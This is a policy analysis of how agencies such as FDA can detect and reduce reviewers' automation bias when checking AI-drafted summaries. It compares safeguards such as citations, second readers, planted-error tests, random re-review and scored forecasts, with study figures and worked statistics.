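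But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% without, so radiologists who copied every diagnosis would have gained five percentage points without reading the explanation. The difference between the two groups was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds. A better test would show the same diagnoses with and without the reasoning.

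The effect may depend on how easily a person can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. For example, if Elsa's explanation is that it left out 12 patients because they never took the drug, and it lists their patient numbers, a reviewer can check this in minutes. An explanation such as "the overall pattern is reassuring" gives the reviewer little to check.

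Confidence displays are meant to direct attention to doubtful outputs. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. The remedy in Qazi and colleagues' follow-up trial shows doctors both the language model's average accuracy and a colour that signals its confidence in each case.

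Showing reviewers a tool's average error rate could correct their idea of how often it errs, but only colour-coding each output shows them which ones to check. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 summaries and marks 100 summaries as doubtful. If 15 of the errors are in those 100, reviewers can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the summaries. The other 900 still contain five errors, which reviewers will probably miss if they take green to mean "checked". An agency can use old files to measure what share of errors fall in the summaries marked doubtful before it shows the colours to reviewers.

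### Links to source passages

EMA advises staff to ask language models for exact quotations, and Finland's planned search tool would require staff to rely on the linked document. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use cited sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited and judged whether each passage supported it. They could then change their own answers.

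Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was also right far more often when most of the doctors thought a passage supported its answer. Their judgement of the citations was therefore useful on average, but the table shows some dangerous exceptions.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and AI was right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
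| Doctor was right and AI was wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Judging first did not protect doctors from wrong answers that seemed well supported. In 15 of 23 such cases, they abandoned a correct answer they had recorded minutes earlier.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have rated a passage more kindly because they already found the answer convincing. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so it doesn't show that removing citations would help.

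A cited passage can be real and still mislead a reviewer. In a drug review, Elsa might state that a drug is safe for people with kidney disease and link to a trial in kidney patients. If those patients took half the proposed dose, the passage concerns the right drug and disease but does not show that the proposed dose is safe for them. Chanda and colleagues propose tests of tools that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject.

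Following links takes time too. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of 40 linked statements needs two hours. Checking ten at random takes half an hour, but if two of the 40 are wrong, the reviewer has only a 44% chance of finding at least one of them.

### A second reader and training

A second reader can work from the application, without the tool or the first reviewer's draft. If each reader catches 75% of errors and their misses are independent, about 6% of errors get past both. The real figure would be higher because the two will share some blind spots. But their mistakes should overlap less than those of Skitka's student pairs, who shared one screen and one aid.

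A second reader has to review the same material as the first, and FDA is short of reviewers. The agency could use second readers for a few critical questions in each drug application, such as the number of deaths. A second review of a food import could be quick, but the second officer would have the same broker's papers as the first.

Training is cheaper, though 20 hours for each of 1,000 reviewers would still take about 11 working years. It also has less direct support than its popularity suggests. Pakistani doctors who received 20 hours of training still made errors when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. Medical studies reviewed by Buçinca and colleagues indicate that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching people about bias does.

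EMA prefers short courses that staff can take when they need them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance may reduce automation bias. A short course could do this by giving reviewers ten summaries from their own field, three of them faulty, and then showing them which faults they missed. Drug reviewers seldom get this kind of feedback from their daily work.

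### Disclosure to the applicant

FDA could also tell a company which parts of a review AI had drafted or calculated, since the company knows its own data best. If a letter states that nine patients had liver injuries and marks the count as generated by Elsa, the company can check it in an afternoon.

Companies have reason to challenge only the errors that hurt them. Showing them where AI contributed to a review therefore helps correct mistaken refusals but does almost nothing about mistaken approvals, which are the greater danger to patients. Disclosure might make reviewers more careful because an outsider will read their work, though making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. It would add little paperwork if the software recorded its contributions, but disputes over harmless AI wording could delay a decision.

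### Planted errors

None of these procedures shows whether an agency's own reviewers catch errors. The agency can test this by planting errors in AI summaries of closed applications, where they can't affect real decisions, and having reviewers check the summaries under normal deadlines. Some summaries should contain no planted errors, so that the agency can also count how often reviewers wrongly change a true statement.

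Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The detection rate is 45/60, or 75%. With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 63% to 84%. The agency could conclude that its reviewers probably miss between about 16% and 37% of errors like the planted ones. That would be enough to reject a claim that experts catch nearly all errors.

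The result, combined with the tool's own error rate, also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers would miss. If 2% of 10,000 statements in real summaries are wrong, reviewers would miss about 50 of the 200 errors, with a range of 32 to 74. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. A planted error that changes a 3 to a 9 may be easier to spot than a model's error about which patients belong in the analysis.

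The formula also treats the 60 errors as independent. If 12 reviewers faced five errors each, a few careless reviewers could account for most of the misses. If results from the same reviewer are moderately correlated (0.2), the interval widens to about 58% to 87%. Five errors per person are also far too few to rank reviewers.

An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, of which half are false statements and half are missing facts. They might catch 28 of the 30 false statements but only 17 of the 30 omissions. They would then rarely make commission errors but would miss 43% of the omissions. An agency that planted only false statements would not detect this weakness.

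To conclude that AI had made its reviewers worse at catching errors, the agency would also need a comparison group that reviewed the same files without AI. If reviewers caught 40 of 60 planted errors in a second test a year later, chance alone could easily explain the fall from 75% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 65%, the agency would need about 330 planted errors in each year's test.

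Reviewers may also try harder if they know they are being tested. An agency can announce that tests will happen without saying which files are tests, but a reviewer may recognise an old application that has been reused. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how carefully reviewers normally work than a low score.

### Random re-review and override rates

Re-review can catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant as tests. The agency picks finished reviews at random, and a second reviewer answers the same questions from the application without using AI or seeing the first reviewer's answers. A third person settles any differences. Re-reviewing also keeps staff in practice and can reveal whether they are losing skills.

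Disagreement between two reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that one made an error, or that the tool caused it. The agency needs to know how often reviewers disagree without AI. If two people working without it normally disagree on 10 of 100 important questions, and the second reviewer disagrees on 12, the tool may have had little effect. Even if the agency finds no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

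For new drugs, FDA would do better to sample questions from many applications than to repeat whole reviews. If 200 questions took three hours each, one reviewer would need about 15 weeks. The equivalent for food imports is to examine a random sample of shipments with low risk scores.

Override rates are more informative when an agency knows which recommendations were right. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The ideal is 100% on both measures. An agency can calculate the same figures if reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's on a sample of files and someone else determines the correct answers.

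*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists, found that those with more experience relied less on AI, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to neglect good advice. A senior reviewer's high override rate could therefore reflect either errors caught or good advice ignored. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If overrides fall by half in the week after a software update, the agency should examine a sample of decisions, since the tool may have improved or just become more persuasive.

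### The case against keeping a human in the loop

Human review requires staff, and some officials doubt that the government has enough. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but with "minimal privileges, minimal role", a sound risk management framework, and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

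Rojas makes a serious argument that a person who approves 500 outputs a day protects nobody, and that the approval may persuade managers that the outputs are safe. Limits on what an agent can do, such as preventing it from deleting files, don't depend on anyone's attention.

Some of the medical evidence also supports him. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model barely helped doctors, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors in the dermatology study did not do better than the AI alone. If a human reviewer adds delay without improving accuracy, an agency could better spend the money for that review elsewhere.

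But restricting an agent's privileges limits its actions, and the main danger in drug review is a false or missing statement. An agent that can only read one application and write one paragraph can still leave out six cases of liver injury. Network monitoring would show that it opened the right files and sent nothing outside the agency. Somebody would have to compare the paragraph with the patient data to find the omission. Continuous monitoring of accuracy therefore still requires people to check outputs, though they can check a sample instead of all of them.

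That tradeoff could be reasonable for sorting public comments or proposing shipments to examine, where individual errors are small and the agency can test a random sample. It would be much worse for drug approvals, which are few and hard to reverse, and where mistakes are slow to emerge. Privileges could also differ by action. For example, an import agent might be allowed to hold a shipment for examination but not to release one, which would prevent it from clearing contaminated food but give officers more work.

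Rojas was speaking about IT and security, and did not propose removing inspectors from meat plants. Other speakers were more cautious. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office said agencies need the expertise to say "that's not right". If cuts remove that expertise, agencies also lose the people who would interpret the monitoring. Athni makes the related point that verifying and correcting AI errors could lengthen FDA reviews instead of shortening them.

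### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Josh Morrison, who runs 1DaySooner, which campaigns for reform of clinical trials and FDA, wants AI to have a larger role in the agency's judgements. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argued that FDA should make numerical forecasts and compare them with what happens. When a company asks to start a trial, FDA would estimate the chance that a participant dies. When the company applies for approval, FDA would predict how many people will take the drug, which side effects will appear and how patients' outcomes will change.

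He proposes doing this in stages. Forecasts made by people or AI would first accompany FDA's ordinary decisions. Later, companies could use the tools to plan their trials. In the last stage, a forecast could trigger a decision by itself. For example, FDA might automatically approve a drug if a system with a good record estimated a more than 95% chance that the drug's benefits exceed its harms fivefold.

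Reviewers seldom learn when they or their tools were wrong. This is a central cause of automation bias, and the first stage addresses it. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer gives a drug a 20% chance of needing a new liver warning within three years, and an AI gives it 60%. If the warning comes, the reviewer scores 0.64 and the AI 0.16. Over many drugs, FDA would learn whose judgement to trust on which questions. Writing down a forecast before seeing the AI's would take a reviewer a few minutes and would also produce an independent judgement.

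Morrison concedes that pharmaceutical forecasting is untested. Forecasts of rare events also take many trials to check. In his example, FDA learns that it has allowed trials with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a death but not trials with a 1 in 100 risk. About 300 similar trials without a death would be enough to rule out a 1 in 100 risk, but ruling out even a 2 in 1,000 risk would take about 1,500. FDA also learns much more about approved drugs than rejected ones, so it could score forecasts that led to approval but rarely those that led to rejection.

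Time is another obstacle. FDA replaced Elsa's underlying model within a year of launch, but a three-year forecast can't be scored until three years have passed. By then, the model with the good record may no longer be in use. FDA could test the new model on the old questions, but its training data might include the answers.

The last stage has further problems. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong about roughly five of every 100 drugs to which it gave a 95% chance. Later data alone cannot settle whether benefits are five times harms, because someone must decide how many extra months of life outweigh a stroke. Companies could also ask the system about one trial design after another. Morrison sees this as a way to find better designs, but a company could find one that exploits the forecaster's mistakes, much as he fears companies would exploit written rules. The first stage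 needs none of this and would be worth testing, provided reviewers record their own forecasts first.

### Safeguards compared

The table lists ways to reduce errors, roughly from best supported to least supported. The last three rows are ways to measure errors, which reduce errors only if the agency acts on the results.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps and questions | Moderate: more right answers when AI was wrong, but still fewer than without AI | Seconds or minutes per output; heavy for busy import desks |
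| Recording a judgement first | Mixed: one of the forcing steps that helped in the meal experiment; no overall gain in Everett and colleagues' trial | About 15% more in short cases; much more in drug review |
| Links to source passages | Mixed: useful on average, but doctors gave up right answers when a wrong one seemed supported | About two hours for 40 statements |
| Explanations | Mixed: may help when easy to check, but can make wrong advice persuasive | Low |
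| Confidence displays | Weak: no significant benefit in the meal experiment | Low once tested |
| Second reader without the tool | Indirect: depends on the readers making different mistakes | Very high, unless limited to key questions |
| Training | Weak: errors remained after 20 hours, with no untrained group for comparison | A few hours to 20 hours per person |
| Disclosure to the applicant | Reasoning only: would mainly expose errors that hurt the company | Low, apart from disputes |
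| Limited privileges for AI agents | Reasoning only: prevents harmful actions, not false statements | Low after set-up |
| Planted errors | Strong for measuring detection of similar errors | Moderate; about 330 errors a year to detect a ten-point fall |
| Random re-review without AI | Strong for finding unexpected errors, if someone settles disagreements | High; about 15 weeks for 200 questions |
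| Override rates | Weak alone; useful when the agency knows which outputs were wrong | Very low |
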